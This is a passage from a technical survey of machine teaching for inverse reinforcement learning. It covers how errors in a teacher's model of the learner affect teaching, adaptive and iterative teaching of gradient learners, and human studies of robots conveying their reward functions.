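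Differences in discount factor can also split a class. In the six-cell grid, an agent should take the detour from the top right if the penalty for the shaded cell is more than 1 + γ² + γ³ times the penalty for a white one. This threshold is always below 3, so if the shaded cell's penalty is 4 times as large, one trajectory teaches learners with any discount factor. If it is 2.7 times as large, a learner with a discount factor of 0.9 should take the detour and one with 0.99 should go straight through.

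The impossibility result depends on each learner interpreting every demonstration as if it came from that learner's own world. Suppose instead that both learners know both models and that the teacher says which learner's world each demonstration fits. If only states 3 and 5 can carry a reward, then choosing *a* in A's world implies that state 5 is worth more than 1.11 times as much as state 3. Choosing *b* in B's world, with p at 0.05, implies that state 5 is worth less than 3.22 times as much as state 3. The two demonstrations no longer conflict, and together they place the ratio between 1.11 and 3.22, just as demonstrations from several environments together narrow the possible rewards.

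### Errors about the world

Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, show that a learner can copy outcomes that the demonstrator reached only by accident. In their example, one action is meant to lead to a state with reward 1 per step but sometimes leads to a state with reward −1. If the action fails 10% of the time for the demonstrator and never for the learner, a maximum-entropy learner that matches how often the demonstrator visits each state will choose to go to the bad state 10% of the time. With a discount factor of 0.9, its expected return is 7.2 instead of 9.

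The paper proves that the loss from such a mismatch is at most γ·R·d/(1 − γ)², where R is the largest absolute reward and d is the largest total difference between the two models' next-state probabilities for any action. In this example, the bound is 18, ten times the actual loss. The paper's remedy is to train the learner as if an opponent controlled it some of the time. Giving the opponent control 10% of the time eliminates the loss in the example. In grid tests, this learner did better than the standard one when the mismatch was large and sometimes slightly worse when it was small, so using it well requires a rough estimate of the mismatch.

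Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, prove that if the form of the reward is unrestricted, a learner with any error in its discount factor or transition probabilities may infer a reward almost unrelated to the true one. Potential-based shaping shows why. Suppose the learner in the six-cell grid assumes a discount factor of 0.91 when the correct one is 0.9. It could add a bonus of 910 for entering the bottom middle cell and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving it, because at 0.91 these cancel. At 0.9 they leave a net gain of 10 per visit, so an agent that optimized this reward would keep entering and leaving the cell. A wrong value for the confidence parameter in the softmax model does not cause this problem.

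Skalse and Abate note that restricting the possible rewards could avoid the problem if the true reward is still among them. For example, the grid's two features rule out the bonus. Giving a learner fewer features can therefore help, but it can also increase the teaching risk.

### How much a wrong picture of the learner costs

Some mistakes about the learner have gradual effects. If the teacher in the five-state example thinks p is just above 0.11 when it is really 0.1, learner B loses only about 0.5, because the two actions are almost equally good. If the teacher thinks p is 0.5 when it is really 0.05, B loses 3.4.

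*Understanding the Power and Limitations of Teaching with Imperfect Knowledge* (Devidze, Mansouri and colleagues, 2020) compares the effects of different mistakes a teacher can make about a learner in classification. The learner starts with a score for every hypothesis and multiplies it by 1 − η each time an example contradicts the hypothesis, where η is the learning rate. Errors about the starting scores are fairly harmless: if the teacher's estimates are all within 50% of the true scores, the learner's final error is at most three times what the teacher intended. Errors about the learning rate can be much more harmful. A teacher who believes η is 0.9 expects three contradicting examples to cut a wrong hypothesis's score to a thousandth of its starting value. If η is really 0.5, an eighth of the score remains after three examples, and the teacher needs ten to reach the target. A teacher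 who underestimates η gives far more examples than necessary.

Errors about the learner's features fall in between. Devidze and colleagues prove that teaching still works if small shifts in the features change few of the labels the hypotheses assign. Their tests with 160 pictures of moths and butterflies agreed with all these results. The tests don't cover rewards, where a single missing feature can leave the learner unable to represent most of what the teacher cares about.

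A teacher's correct model of the learner can also go out of date. Mirenzi and Admoni call this teacher-model drift and measure it in bits. Suppose one teacher gives a lesson that rules out three quarters of the remaining reward functions while another teacher is absent. The absent teacher's model is then two bits out of date, and the next comparison that teacher chooses can provide up to two bits less information.

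Most of the failures that Devidze and colleagues saw with a wrong learning rate came from stopping at the wrong time. They suggest that the teacher should decide when to stop by watching the learner's actual progress.

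## Adapting the demonstrations to the learner's progress

A teacher who can watch the learner can be *adaptive*, giving one demonstration, observing what the learner now does, and then choosing the next, as a driving instructor does. SCOT and its extensions instead choose a whole *batch* of demonstrations in advance, regardless of how the learner responds. Whether adaptive teaching reduces the number of demonstrations depends on how the learner updates.

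### When watching cannot help

*Understanding the Role of Adaptivity in Machine Teaching* (Chen, Singla and colleagues, 2018) compares two teachers of a learner that keeps a version space and always picks a hypothesis from it. One teacher sees the learner's current hypothesis after every example, and the other knows only the learner's starting hypothesis. If the learner has no preferences between hypotheses, or one fixed ranking of them, both teachers need the same number of examples in the worst case. Both can work out the version space from the examples already given, and the learner is certain to pick the target only when every other remaining hypothesis ranks below it. The learner's earlier guesses don't affect when this happens.

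Watching the learner can still lower the average number of demonstrations needed. In the six-cell grid, teaching that the shaded cell carries a penalty of 2 takes two state-action pairs. After the first pair, which shows a move left from the top-right cell, two kinds of behavior remain possible. A learner that picks one at random is right half the time, and a teacher who sees that it chose correctly can stop. The average falls to 1.5 pairs, but the worst case is still two.

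The gain can be much larger if the learner's next guess depends on its current one. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, each guess is a region of a grid made up of one or two rectangles, and the learner prefers to change its guess as little as possible. Suppose it starts with two rectangles and the target is one. A teacher who can't see the learner's guesses has to rule out the initial rectangles almost cell by cell, while one who can see them needs a number of examples that grows only with the logarithm of the initial area.

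Chen and colleagues find that such a gain requires the learner's preferences to depend on its current hypothesis and to include ties. Without ties, the teacher could predict every guess and would not need to observe the learner. The same is true of any learner with a known starting point and a known, deterministic update rule, including the learner in the next example.

### One step of a gradient learner

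Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017), in *Iterative Machine Teaching*, studied learners that do not keep a version space. Their learner holds a single vector of weights w. After each example, it moves the weights a short way in the direction that most reduces its error on that example:

w_{t+1} = w_t − ηg,

where g is the gradient of the error and η is the learning rate. Substituting this into the squared distance from the target w\* and multiplying out gives

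‖w_{t+1} − w\*‖² = ‖w_t − w\*‖² + η²‖g‖² − 2η(w_t − w\*)·g.

The teacher wants the sum of the last two terms to be as low as possible. Liu and colleagues call ‖g‖² the difficulty of the example, because the gradient is large when the learner's answer is far off. The size of the gradient also sets the length of the step. They call (w_t − w\*)·g the example's usefulness, because it measures how far the step goes toward the target. A long step in roughly the right direction can therefore leave the learner farther from the target than a short one would.

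For example, a learner fits a line y = θx. The true slope is 1, the learner's current estimate is 0, and the step size η is 0.5. With half the squared error as the loss, the point (1, 1) moves the estimate to 0.5, and (1.41, 1.41) moves it almost exactly to 1. The point (2, 2) moves it to 2, so the error is as large as before. If the teacher can't show points with x above 1, the best choice is (1, 1) every time. Each showing halves the error, and ten bring it below 0.001.

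Liu and colleagues prove that when the teacher can construct any example up to a certain size, and the error function meets some conditions, the number of examples needed grows only like log(1/ε). This number counts updates, so it can't be compared with a teaching dimension. An ordinary least-squares learner, which processes the whole batch at once, would get the slope from a single point. The advantage over random examples can also be smaller than this slow growth makes it seem. If x is drawn at random between 0 and 1 in the example above, the learner typically needs about 35 points instead of ten, and that number also grows logarithmically because every point lies exactly on the line.

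The order of the examples also matters. In Liu and colleagues' tests, shuffling the teacher's selected examples consistently slowed learning. The teacher tended to start with easy examples and progress to hard ones. Gradients are usually large at first, so the main danger is overshooting, but near the target even a hard example causes only a small step.

### The same step for reward weights

Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied this to a maximum-entropy learner that receives one trajectory at a time. The learner computes a softmax policy from its current weights and works out what feature counts this policy would produce from the trajectory's starting state. It then updates

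w_{t+1} = w_t + η(μ(demonstration) − μ(learner's policy)),

as in ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, but from a single demonstration. Their *omniscient* teacher knows w_t, η and this rule. It picks the starting state and trajectory that bring the weights closest to a target. The target may differ from the teacher's own weights. A softmax learner still makes mistakes when it has the true weights, so the teacher aims for weights under which the learner's behavior is nearly optimal.

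In the six-cell grid, suppose for simplicity that the learner always follows its best policy and has weights of −1 and −2, so it wrongly cuts through the shaded cell from the top right. It already behaves like the teacher from every other cell, so a demonstration there would change nothing. From the top right, the demonstrated detour has feature counts of (4.095, 0), while the learner's route has (1.81, 0.9). One update with η = 0.2 changes the weights to about −0.54 and −2.18, and the learner then behaves correctly everywhere. With η = 0.5, the weights become 0.14 and −2.45. These are slightly closer to −1 and −4 than the original weights, but the learner now treats white cells as rewarding, so it never exits and its loss rises from 1.3 to 5.9.

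Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that the omniscient teacher needs a number of trajectories that grows like log(1/ε) to bring the policy loss below ε, under these conditions:

- At every step, the teacher has a demonstration that moves the weights almost straight toward the target.
- The learner's reward function changes smoothly with its weights, and some weights give it a policy within ε/2 of the teacher's value.
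- The teacher knows such weights.

The condition on the available demonstrations is very strict. The permitted deviation from a straight line shrinks like ε⁴, so reducing the loss tenfold requires demonstrations that are 10,000 times better aimed. For two features, a discount factor of 0.9, rewards of up to 4 and an ε of 0.25, the proof requires the weights to come within a billionth of the target. In the grid, the only demonstration that had any effect was not well aimed, since it moved the white weight more than the shaded one. The theorem therefore explains why this kind of teaching can be fast in an environment with many different trajectories, but it gives no usable estimate for a small environment.

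Kamalaruban and colleagues also point out that fast convergence makes the learner easy to attack, because someone with a harmful target could steer it just as quickly.

### A teacher who sees only behavior

A real teacher rarely knows a learner's weights or its update rule. For classification, Liu and colleagues tried a teacher that sees only the learner's outputs, trains its own copy of the learner to match them, and chooses examples for the copy. This teacher taught a learner to tell handwritten digits apart almost as fast as the omniscient teacher did. In a follow-up, *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching*, Liu, Dai and colleagues (2017) let the teacher give the learner exams to estimate what it knows.

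Kamalaruban and colleagues' *black-box* teacher also relies on tests. It knows the true reward, estimates the learner's policy from test runs, and demonstrates wherever the learner's behavior and the teacher's differ most in value. This follows from the omniscient teacher's rule. The usefulness of a demonstration,

(w\* − w_t)·(μ(demonstration) − μ(learner's policy)),

is the sum of two amounts: how much worse the learner's behavior is under the teacher's weights, and how much better it is under the learner's own. In the grid example, these are 1.3 and 0.5. The black-box teacher can measure only the 1.3, and it ignores the danger of overshooting.

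They tested both teachers in a driving simulator with 40 two-lane roads, five of each of eight types. Each road was ten cells long. The reward had eight features, with penalties ranging from 0.5 for driving on grass to 10 for hitting a pedestrian. The learner had already practiced on four types of road and could avoid cars and stones, but it still had to learn to stay off the grass, keep out of the carpool lane and keep its distance from pedestrians.

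On average over ten runs, the omniscient teacher brought the weights to the target fastest. The black-box teacher was slower, but much faster than a teacher who chose demonstrations at random. On roads with a carpool lane, the black-box teacher reduced the policy loss faster than the omniscient teacher did, because it immediately chose the roads where the learner's loss was greatest.

These comparisons count demonstrations but not test drives. After every five demonstrations, the black-box teacher had the learner drive each of the 40 roads five times, which is 200 test drives, or 40 per demonstration.

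The black-box teacher can also get stuck, because it chooses demonstrations by the size of the loss, regardless of whether they are reducing it. In another experiment, the carpool lane was worth 1 point, or −5 if police were present, and the learner's linear reward could not represent this combination. The loss on those roads never fell, so the teacher kept demonstrating there, and the learner ended up worse overall than with random demonstrations. The problem disappeared when the learner's reward function included squared terms.

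### Difficulty for the teacher and for the learner

Yengera, Devidze and colleagues (2021), in *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations*, found a rule that needs neither the true reward nor the learner's update rule. They define the difficulty of a demonstration for a policy as

1 / (the product of the policy's probabilities for the demonstrated actions).

The teacher shows the demonstration with the highest ratio of difficulty for the learner to difficulty for the teacher. If the teacher would always take a certain detour and the learner would take it 5% of the time, the ratio is 20. For a route that the learner already takes 80% of the time, the ratio is 1.25, so the teacher shows the detour.

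This rule is closely related to the omniscient teacher's. For a maximum-entropy learner in a deterministic environment, the logarithm of the ratio equals the demonstration's usefulness plus a constant. A teacher who can see the learner's policy can therefore rank demonstrations by usefulness without knowing the learner's weights. If the learner compares each demonstration with its own behavior from the same starting state, as in the driving tests, the constant depends on that state, so the ranking is exact only among demonstrations with the same starting state.

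Yengera and colleagues also state that the number of demonstrations grows like log(1/ε), where ε is now the distance to the target weights. As printed, the proof does not establish this for small ε. It treats the learner's own feature counts as an error and requires a learning rate that keeps this error small. The proof's other conditions allow such a rate only if the learner's weights start within ε²/4 of the target. For any ε below 4, the learner would then already be within ε of the target before the first demonstration.

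The case for the method therefore depends on experiments in the same kind of driving simulator, with the more complicated carpool rule. Over ten runs, the ratio rule did better than random demonstrations, SCOT, and versions of the rule that used only the teacher's or only the learner's difficulty. It did about as well as the black-box teacher and better than the omniscient one. The omniscient teacher pushes the learner toward one particular set of weights, which does not reliably improve the learner's behavior when the reward is nonlinear.

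SCOT's poor result is not surprising, because its small set is sufficient for a learner that remembers every half-space constraint, while a gradient learner takes one limited step per demonstration and later steps can undo earlier ones. In one run, the learner had mastered crowded roads before the lessons began but later got worse at them, and the ratio teacher then returned to them. A fixed batch can't respond to such a lapse. The teacher does not seem to need constant updates, though, since checking the learner's policy only once every 40 demonstrations worked about as well as checking it every time.

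A learner can also order the demonstrations itself using the ratio, if a formula replaces the teacher's difficulty. Yengera and colleagues trained a neural network to copy shortest paths on 16,900 small grids with mud and bombs. They defined a grid's difficulty as the number of goals times the number of optimal paths, divided by the best achievable reward. The network improved faster when the grids were ordered by the ratio than when they were in random order, but ordering them by the learner's difficulty alone worked about as well.

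### One test run per round

*Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback* (Zayanov, Melo and Lopes, 2023) replaced the hundreds of test drives with one per round. The teacher picks a starting state, watches the learner drive once from there, and then gives one demonstration. A single drive shows little of the learner's policy, so the teacher has to do inverse reinforcement learning on the learner.

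In each round, the teacher first chooses the test's starting state, using a version of the risk-based strategy from active IRL to find the state where its estimate of the learner could be most wrong. It then updates its estimate of the learner's reward weights with a maximum-entropy method, starting from the previous estimate and using only the newest drive. Finally, it picks a demonstration using Yengera and colleagues' ratio.

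They compared this method with four others on 40 simulated roads, with 16 random seeds. The table shows the average number of rounds each teacher needed to reduce the learner's policy loss to a given level.

| Teacher | Loss of 2 | Loss of 1 | Loss of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random demonstrations, no tests | 16 | 36 | 96 |
| One test per round, random start | 13 | 25 | 49 |
| One test per round, chosen start | 8 | 19 | 46 |
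| One test per round, old tests treated as current | 31 | 54 | 102 |
| Learner's policy fully visible | 5 | 11 | 27 |

Choosing where to test helped most at the beginning, but it had saved only three rounds out of 49 by the time the loss reached 0.5. The teacher that treated old tests as current used standard IRL methods, which assume that all the observed drives come from one unchanging policy. But the learner had changed since the early drives, and this teacher did worse than one that never tested the learner.

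The savings largely disappear if test drives count too. The best teacher with limited feedback needed 46 demonstrations and 46 tests to reach a loss of 0.5, or 92 trajectories, compared with 96 for random teaching. At one of the other two loss levels, the total was 38 with limited feedback and 36 with random teaching, and at the other it was 16 for both. Watching the learner is therefore worthwhile in this setting only if a test takes clearly less effort than a demonstration, as it might when a robot practices in simulation and a person has to demonstrate by hand.

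The learner in these tests copied actions without inferring a reward, although the teacher modeled it as pursuing one. The method still worked, which suggests that the teacher's model can be wrong about how the learner works internally as long as it predicts the learner's behavior. Zayanov and colleagues have not proved that the method converges.

### Learners that report what they know

In recent work, the learner also helps keep the teacher informed. Mirenzi and Admoni use an *understanding statement* to address teacher-model drift, which occurs when the teacher's model of the learner goes out of date. The learner shows the teacher a pair of trajectories, ordered by its current beliefs, to indicate something it has already learned.

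The simplest statement the learner can make summarizes its average belief. To make a better one, the learner models what the teacher thinks the learner knows, then picks the statement that rules out as much of the teacher's outdated view as possible while remaining true to the learner's own beliefs. In the paper's two-dimensional example, the teacher has missed two bits of teaching. The tailored statement recovers both bits, while the summary recovers only 0.68 bits.

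With four teachers taking turns, the number of rounds needed to match the true reward well grew in proportion to the number of features. Outdated pictures raised the rate from about 0.8 rounds per feature to 1.1, and tailored statements reduced it to 0.95. For 20 features, that is about 16, 22 and 19 rounds. Summaries helped with 10 features but were no better than silence with 20 or more.

Mirenzi and Admoni then had 101 people teach a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. Each person took turns with a hidden computer teacher. The robot's final beliefs were closest to the true reward when it made tailored statements, but the effects were small (0.30 standard deviations over no statements and 0.24 over summaries). In the rounds taught by people, the robot's expected loss fell more with tailored statements than with no statements, but not significantly more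 than with summaries.

Some interactive IRL involves no teaching. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization* (2026) considers a car that has to infer a pedestrian's reward while both are crossing an intersection. The pedestrian is only trying to get across, but the car can influence the evidence it gets because its movements change what the pedestrian does.

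## When the learner is a person

A teacher can in principle know how a robot will respond to demonstrations because somebody wrote its learning algorithm, but has no such algorithm to consult when the learner is a person. Several research groups have studied human learners by reversing the usual roles. A robot chooses demonstrations of its behavior based on its own reward function, and people try to infer its goal. The practical aim is to help passengers, co-workers and owners predict what a robot will do. The experiments also test the theory by checking whether demonstrations chosen by an algorithm work on people.

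### Teaching people how a car drives

In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) taught people the driving style of a simulated car. The car's reward combined five features, including its distance from another car, how much it turned and how close it came to its goal. The teacher could choose from 21,216 highway situations, and the person watched the car drive optimally in each one chosen.

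A learner with exact inference rejects every reward under which the observed trajectory is not optimal. In the six-cell grid, a wide range of weights leads to the same route, but a car can vary its path continuously, so any change in the weights shifts its best path at least slightly. One example was therefore enough for this learner to rule out every other candidate reward. A person watching a car merge can't see such small differences, so Huang and colleagues also modeled learners who compare trajectories only roughly.

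These models differ in how a learner treats a candidate reward whose best path differs from the observed one. Suppose the two paths are half a meter apart on average. A learner with a fixed tolerance of one meter keeps the candidate, while one that weighs evidence gradually might multiply its probability by e⁻¹, or 0.37. If the paths are three meters apart, the first learner drops the candidate and the second multiplies its probability by e⁻⁶, or 0.0025. The models also measure distance differently, by the gap between the paths, the difference in reward, or whether the car follows the same broad strategy, such as merging in front of another car. The gradual model that uses the difference in reward is equivalent to maximum-entropy IRL.

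Each participant saw the examples that one of the models selected. For each of six new situations, they then picked which of four trajectories best fit the car's style and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. A wrong answer counted as minus the confidence rating. Among the 161 people who passed an attention check, those whose examples came from the tolerant model based on paths did best, scoring significantly higher than those who saw the exact model's single example (p = 0.025). However, Huang and colleagues picked this model for the comparison because it had done best out of five, which makes a chance result more likely. Most of the other models did little better than exact inference. Huang and colleagues also set the tolerance so that the algorithm would find several examples worth showing, rather than basing it on measurements of people.

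The number of examples had almost no correlation with how well people did (r = 0.03). Eight examples from random situations worked almost as well as the best model's examples, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.23). The random examples also appeared to work better than the exact model's single example.

If people had watched the car merge in front of another car but never behind one, they tended to expect it always to merge in front, and did worse than if they had seen no merging at all. An ideal learner would not need to see both strategies, because the reward weights determine when the car uses each one. Huang and colleagues then made the algorithm add examples until it had covered every strategy. A new group taught with these examples did significantly better than people taught with random situations, though only just (p = 0.049). Random examples of every strategy did not produce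 a significant improvement, so covering the strategies was probably not enough by itself.

### SCOT's demonstrations and human learners

In *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021) tested SCOT, the set cover algorithm, on people. Participants watched an agent in three small grid worlds. In one, the agent delivered a package and could avoid mud; in another, it chose between two goals; and in the third, it could pick up a skateboard that reduced the penalty for moving. Abstract shapes stood for the objects so that people couldn't guess the rewards from everyday knowledge. Participants knew which features mattered but had to infer their weights, then draw the agent's best route in new grids.

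In a study with 54 people, SCOT chose two or three demonstrations per task for one group. Two other groups saw the same number of demonstrations, chosen to rule out fewer reward functions. People found the best route in 61% of tests after SCOT's demonstrations, 65% after moderately informative ones and 67% after the least informative ones. The differences were not significant, and with 18 people per group the study could have missed a modest advantage for SCOT. Participants tended to rate SCOT's demonstrations as less informative than the others.

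The measure behind SCOT was much better at predicting which questions people would find hard. Lee and colleagues classed a test as difficult if few reward weights would lead to the correct route. In the six-cell grid, for example, half of all weight directions give the right route from the bottom left, but only 6% do from the top right. Someone with a rough idea of the reward would probably get the first right and could easily get the second wrong. Across their two studies, people answered 89% of easy tests correctly, 68% of medium ones and 36% of hard ones. The size of a behavioral equivalence class indicated how precisely a person had to understand the reward to answer a question, but not how much they would learn from seeing the answer.

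In the second study, 108 people saw five demonstrations per task. Showing them from easiest to hardest was no better than the reverse order. People who saw only highly informative demonstrations got 46% correct on hard tests, compared with 34% for those who worked up to them, but did no better overall. Visual presentation mattered more. When Lee and colleagues removed irrelevant objects and made consecutive scenes look alike, so that the object that changed the agent's route stood out, people scored 45% on hard tests, compared with 31% when demonstrations were chosen to be cluttered and dissimilar. Clutter makes no difference to an ideal learner, because mud that the agent would never cross adds no useful constraint.

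### The route a person expects

SCOT's constraints come from alternatives that change one action and then return to the robot's own policy. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that people imagine different alternatives. In their example, a delivery robot's penalty for crossing mud equals the penalty for taking three steps. The robot first takes a two-step detour around mud, from which a person can infer that mud carries a penalty but not how large it is. In the next scene, a detour would take four extra steps, so the robot drives through. A person who thinks the penalty is very high expects it to go all the way around. Changing one action does not produce this route. It produces routes such as starting a detour and then crossing the mud anyway, which would make no sense under any reward in the task.

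Lee and colleagues' algorithm samples weights w′ that the person might currently believe in and works out the route each would lead to. It then uses the constraint

w·(μ(robot's policy) − μ(best policy under w′)) ≥ 0,

where both feature counts begin at the demonstration's starting state. The algorithm shows the demonstration that would rule out the largest share of the person's remaining beliefs, updates its picture of those beliefs and repeats. For some participants, it also introduced the reward features gradually, starting with demonstrations that involved only two of them.

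The study had 212 participants after exclusions. Every group's demonstrations would have left an ideal learner with the same set of possible rewards, yet people's results differed:

| Alternatives used to choose demonstrations | Features introduced | Easy tests correct | Hard tests correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-action changes | All at once | 91% | 39% |
| One-action changes | Gradually | 88% | 35% |
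| Routes the person might expect | All at once | 75% | 42% |
| Routes the person might expect | Gradually | 91% | 45% |

Taking people's expectations into account raised the average on hard tests from 37% to 44% (p = 0.048) and lowered it on easy tests from 90% to 83%, with no significant effect overall. The loss on easy tests came from the group that was introduced to all the features at once. Lee and colleagues suggest that the early demonstrations may have differed too much from what people expected. People who saw these surprising demonstrations also reported more mental effort, and the group that was introduced to the features gradually reported the most.

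### Lessons, tests and second attempts

All these algorithms assumed that people had learned what each demonstration was supposed to teach. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) added tests to check this. Its system divides the reward into small lessons, such as the lower and upper limits on the penalty for crossing mud. After the demonstrations for a lesson, the person predicts the robot's route in a new scene. If the prediction is wrong, the system shows the correct route next to the predicted one, gives another demonstration aimed at the mistake and tests the person again. If they fail again, it keeps testing and correcting them until they get one right.

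To choose these demonstrations, the system keeps a set of reward weights that the person might believe in. A demonstration makes weights that violate its half-space constraints less likely but does not eliminate them, because the person may not learn what it was meant to teach. Suppose a demonstration should have taught someone that the penalty for mud is at least two steps, but their test answer implies a smaller penalty. No weights satisfy both constraints, so strict half-spaces would leave no possible beliefs. The system's model can instead shift back toward a low penalty for mud.

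The study compared three kinds of teaching, with 68 people in each group after exclusions. Lee and colleagues measured regret, the policy loss of the routes people predicted.

| Teaching | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 0.42 |
| Demonstrations, tests and corrections | 0.29 |
| The same, with extra demonstrations and tests after mistakes | 0.24 |

The full system reduced regret by 43% compared with demonstrations alone (p = 0.027). The middle group showed most of this reduction but did not differ significantly from either of the other groups, so the study can't show how much the extra help after mistakes contributed. The benefit came mainly from the harder skateboard task, where average regret fell from 0.62 to 0.33.

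The groups had the same median number of demonstrations and tests, 11 for deliveries and 22 for the skateboard, so the full system did better without more interactions. These numbers are still large for tasks with three reward weights, since two demonstrations per task were enough for SCOT's ideal learner in similar tasks in the 2021 study. People's ratings of how well they understood the robot did not differ significantly between the groups, so these ratings were a poor substitute for a test.

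### Showing people a mistake

In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) asked whether people would also benefit from seeing wrong behavior. Mathematics teachers sometimes ask students to find and correct an error in a worked solution, and some classroom studies have found that this helps students remember more.

In theory, showing a wrong route next to the right one should add nothing for an ideal learner, because the optimal demonstration already implies that the right route is at least as good as any other from the same start. But a person might not have thought of the wrong route, or might not have noticed why it was worse.

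Narayan gave 39 people the same optimal demonstrations of a delivery robot and a skateboarding robot, followed by one of three kinds of practice test. One group predicted the robot's route, another also explained its prediction, and the third saw a wrong route, explained the mistake, then gave the right route and explained it. The wrong routes were common mistakes from Lee and colleagues' 2024 study. Everyone who answered a practice test incorrectly saw their answer next to the correct one. All 39 people took a final test immediately, and 30 of them took another one 24 to 36 hours later.

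The kind of practice had no significant effect on any measure. Between the two final tests, average scores improved in both groups that wrote explanations and fell in the group that only made predictions. Narayan interprets this as a sign of better retention, but the differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59 for correct answers and 0.23 for regret). Regret fell most in the group that explained only its own predictions, but five of its 13 members did not return for the second test. Narayan estimates that a study would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40, to detect effects like those in earlier work.

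The result therefore doesn't show whether teachers should stick to optimal behavior. Even a significant benefit would have been hard to interpret, because the people who saw wrong routes also had to write explanations, and the comparison group also saw wrong routes whenever it made a mistake.

### Which assumptions people break

The evidence is strongest against the assumption that people do exact inference. *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019) used SCOT to choose six four-step trajectories in a 9-by-9 grid. A simulated maximum-entropy learner given these trajectories predicted the agent's action correctly in all nine test cells. People who saw the same trajectories were right 37% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Some thought the agent was heading for the center of the screen, although they had been told that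 it cared only about tile colors.

Imperfect memory can't explain this gap, because the trajectories stayed on the screen while people answered. Forgetting caused some confusion in Lee and colleagues' 2021 studies, where participants couldn't replay earlier demonstrations. Some mistook two similar scenes for the same one and thought the agent had behaved inconsistently. In the 2022 study, people could replay the demonstrations before the tests, and they still got only 40% of the hard tests right. So people don't have the perfect memory that the theory assumes, but these experiments don't show how much forgetting hurts their performance.

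Some evidence suggests that people consider different alternatives from the ones in the theory. Choosing demonstrations with people's likely expectations in mind helped on hard tests, but the effect was small and results on easy tests got worse. The 2022 study also relied on a guess about what people expected and did not ask them.

Some people do not infer a reward. In another of Lage and colleagues' tasks, participants predicted which drugs an agent would give to a simulated HIV patient, whose blood measurements appeared as unfamiliar bar charts. When they described their method, 78% said they had looked for similar cases and copied the action, and one person described reasoning about what the agent was trying to achieve. Participants predicted 45% of actions correctly after seeing demonstrations chosen for a learner that copies, compared with 33% after seeing demonstrations chosen by SCOT.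 In the grid task, more people described inferring the agent's preferences than copying its actions. Those who inferred preferences were right 66% of the time, compared with 27% for those who copied. Most of Narayan's participants who wrote explanations also reasoned about rewards, but they had to explain every answer, which may have encouraged them to think that way.

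## How people's demonstrations compare with optimal teaching sets

When a person teaches a machine, the theory's benchmark is the smallest set of examples that would have taught the target. The first comparisons with this benchmark used classification tasks, where the optimal set is easy to write down.

### Teaching a robot what a house is

In *Optimality of Human Teachers for Robot Learners*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2010) had people teach a humanoid robot a concept using paper shapes. Each example was a pair of pieces, one above the other, with six features: the color, shape and size of each piece. A "house" was any pair with a pink triangle on top of a square, and the other three features didn't matter. The robot kept track of every rule of this kind that fit the examples.

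The smallest teaching set has five examples. The first is a house, which leaves 64 possible rules, because any combination of its six features could define a house. A second house that differs in all three irrelevant features leaves eight. The teacher then shows three examples that are not houses, each with one relevant feature changed, which reduce the possible rules to four, then two, then one.

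In the first experiment, 24 people taught the robot without any advice. Of these, 22 started with a house, but only two ever changed all three irrelevant features at once. Just over a third of the negative examples halved the number of remaining rules. The others changed too much at once or added nothing new. Six people taught the exact concept, using 10.7 examples on average. Another eight stopped with several rules remaining, but by then the robot classified every pair correctly by majority vote.

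In the second experiment, 20 people taught a simulated robot two concepts, the first without advice. Before the second, Cakmak and Thomaz asked half of them to use as few examples and questions as possible, and explained the optimal strategy to the other half. Asking for efficiency hardly changed the kinds of examples people gave. Only two of the ten people in that group taught the exact concept, probably because many stopped too early. Of the ten who were told the strategy, three taught the exact concept, one of them in five examples. Seven gave good positive examples, but people had trouble with the negative ones, often changing the same feature again instead of moving on to the next. For example, after showing that an "ice cream" can't have an orange cone, they might show that it can't have a green one.

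How much this matters depends on the learner. If a learner assumes that every feature shared by the positive examples is required, the two houses are enough without negative examples. Preference-based teaching uses this kind of default. Most people who knew the strategy gave enough examples for such a learner.

Cakmak and Thomaz (2014) tested advice of this kind, which they call *teaching guidance*, on a larger scale in *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*. In their first experiment, 160 crowdworkers taught categories of cartoon faces with 8 or 16 features. Without guidance, 17 of 80 people taught the exact category, one of them with the smallest possible set. With step-by-step guidance, 41 of 80 taught it exactly, 17 of them with the smallest set. After the learner had seen as many examples as the optimal set contains, its average accuracy was 39% without guidance and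 82% with it. Of the 80 guided teachers, 57 reported no problems with the instructions, so at least 40 people made mistakes without noticing.

Vaguer advice to vary the positive examples widely and choose negative examples that were almost positive also helped, though less. Its advantage is that it also applies to learners with no known optimal strategy. In one test, people used photographs to teach a learner to recognize polar bears. Guided teachers understood the advice but applied it to features the learner didn't have. They often picked a certain picture of a panda as a near miss, but the learner compared only colors, and by that measure the panda was not a near miss.

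Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that people teach a machine as they would teach a person. Many participants changed irrelevant features one at a time, which wastes examples on this learner but could help a human student who would lose track of several changes at once. They therefore call people's teaching suboptimal only for the learners they tested. They also propose that the person give two very different positive examples and the learner then ask about the remaining features one by one. This takes no more examples than the optimal set and spares people the part of teaching they find hardest.

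### Starting with clear cases

For a threshold, the smallest teaching set is two examples, one on each side of the boundary. In *How Do Humans Teach*, Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011) tested whether people would choose such a pair. They asked 31 people to teach a robot which everyday objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each participant first arranged photo cards of the objects along a ruler, from least to most graspable, and labeled each one. They then held up cards for the robot, using as few as they thought necessary. The robot followed movement with its gaze but, unknown to the participants, did not learn or respond.

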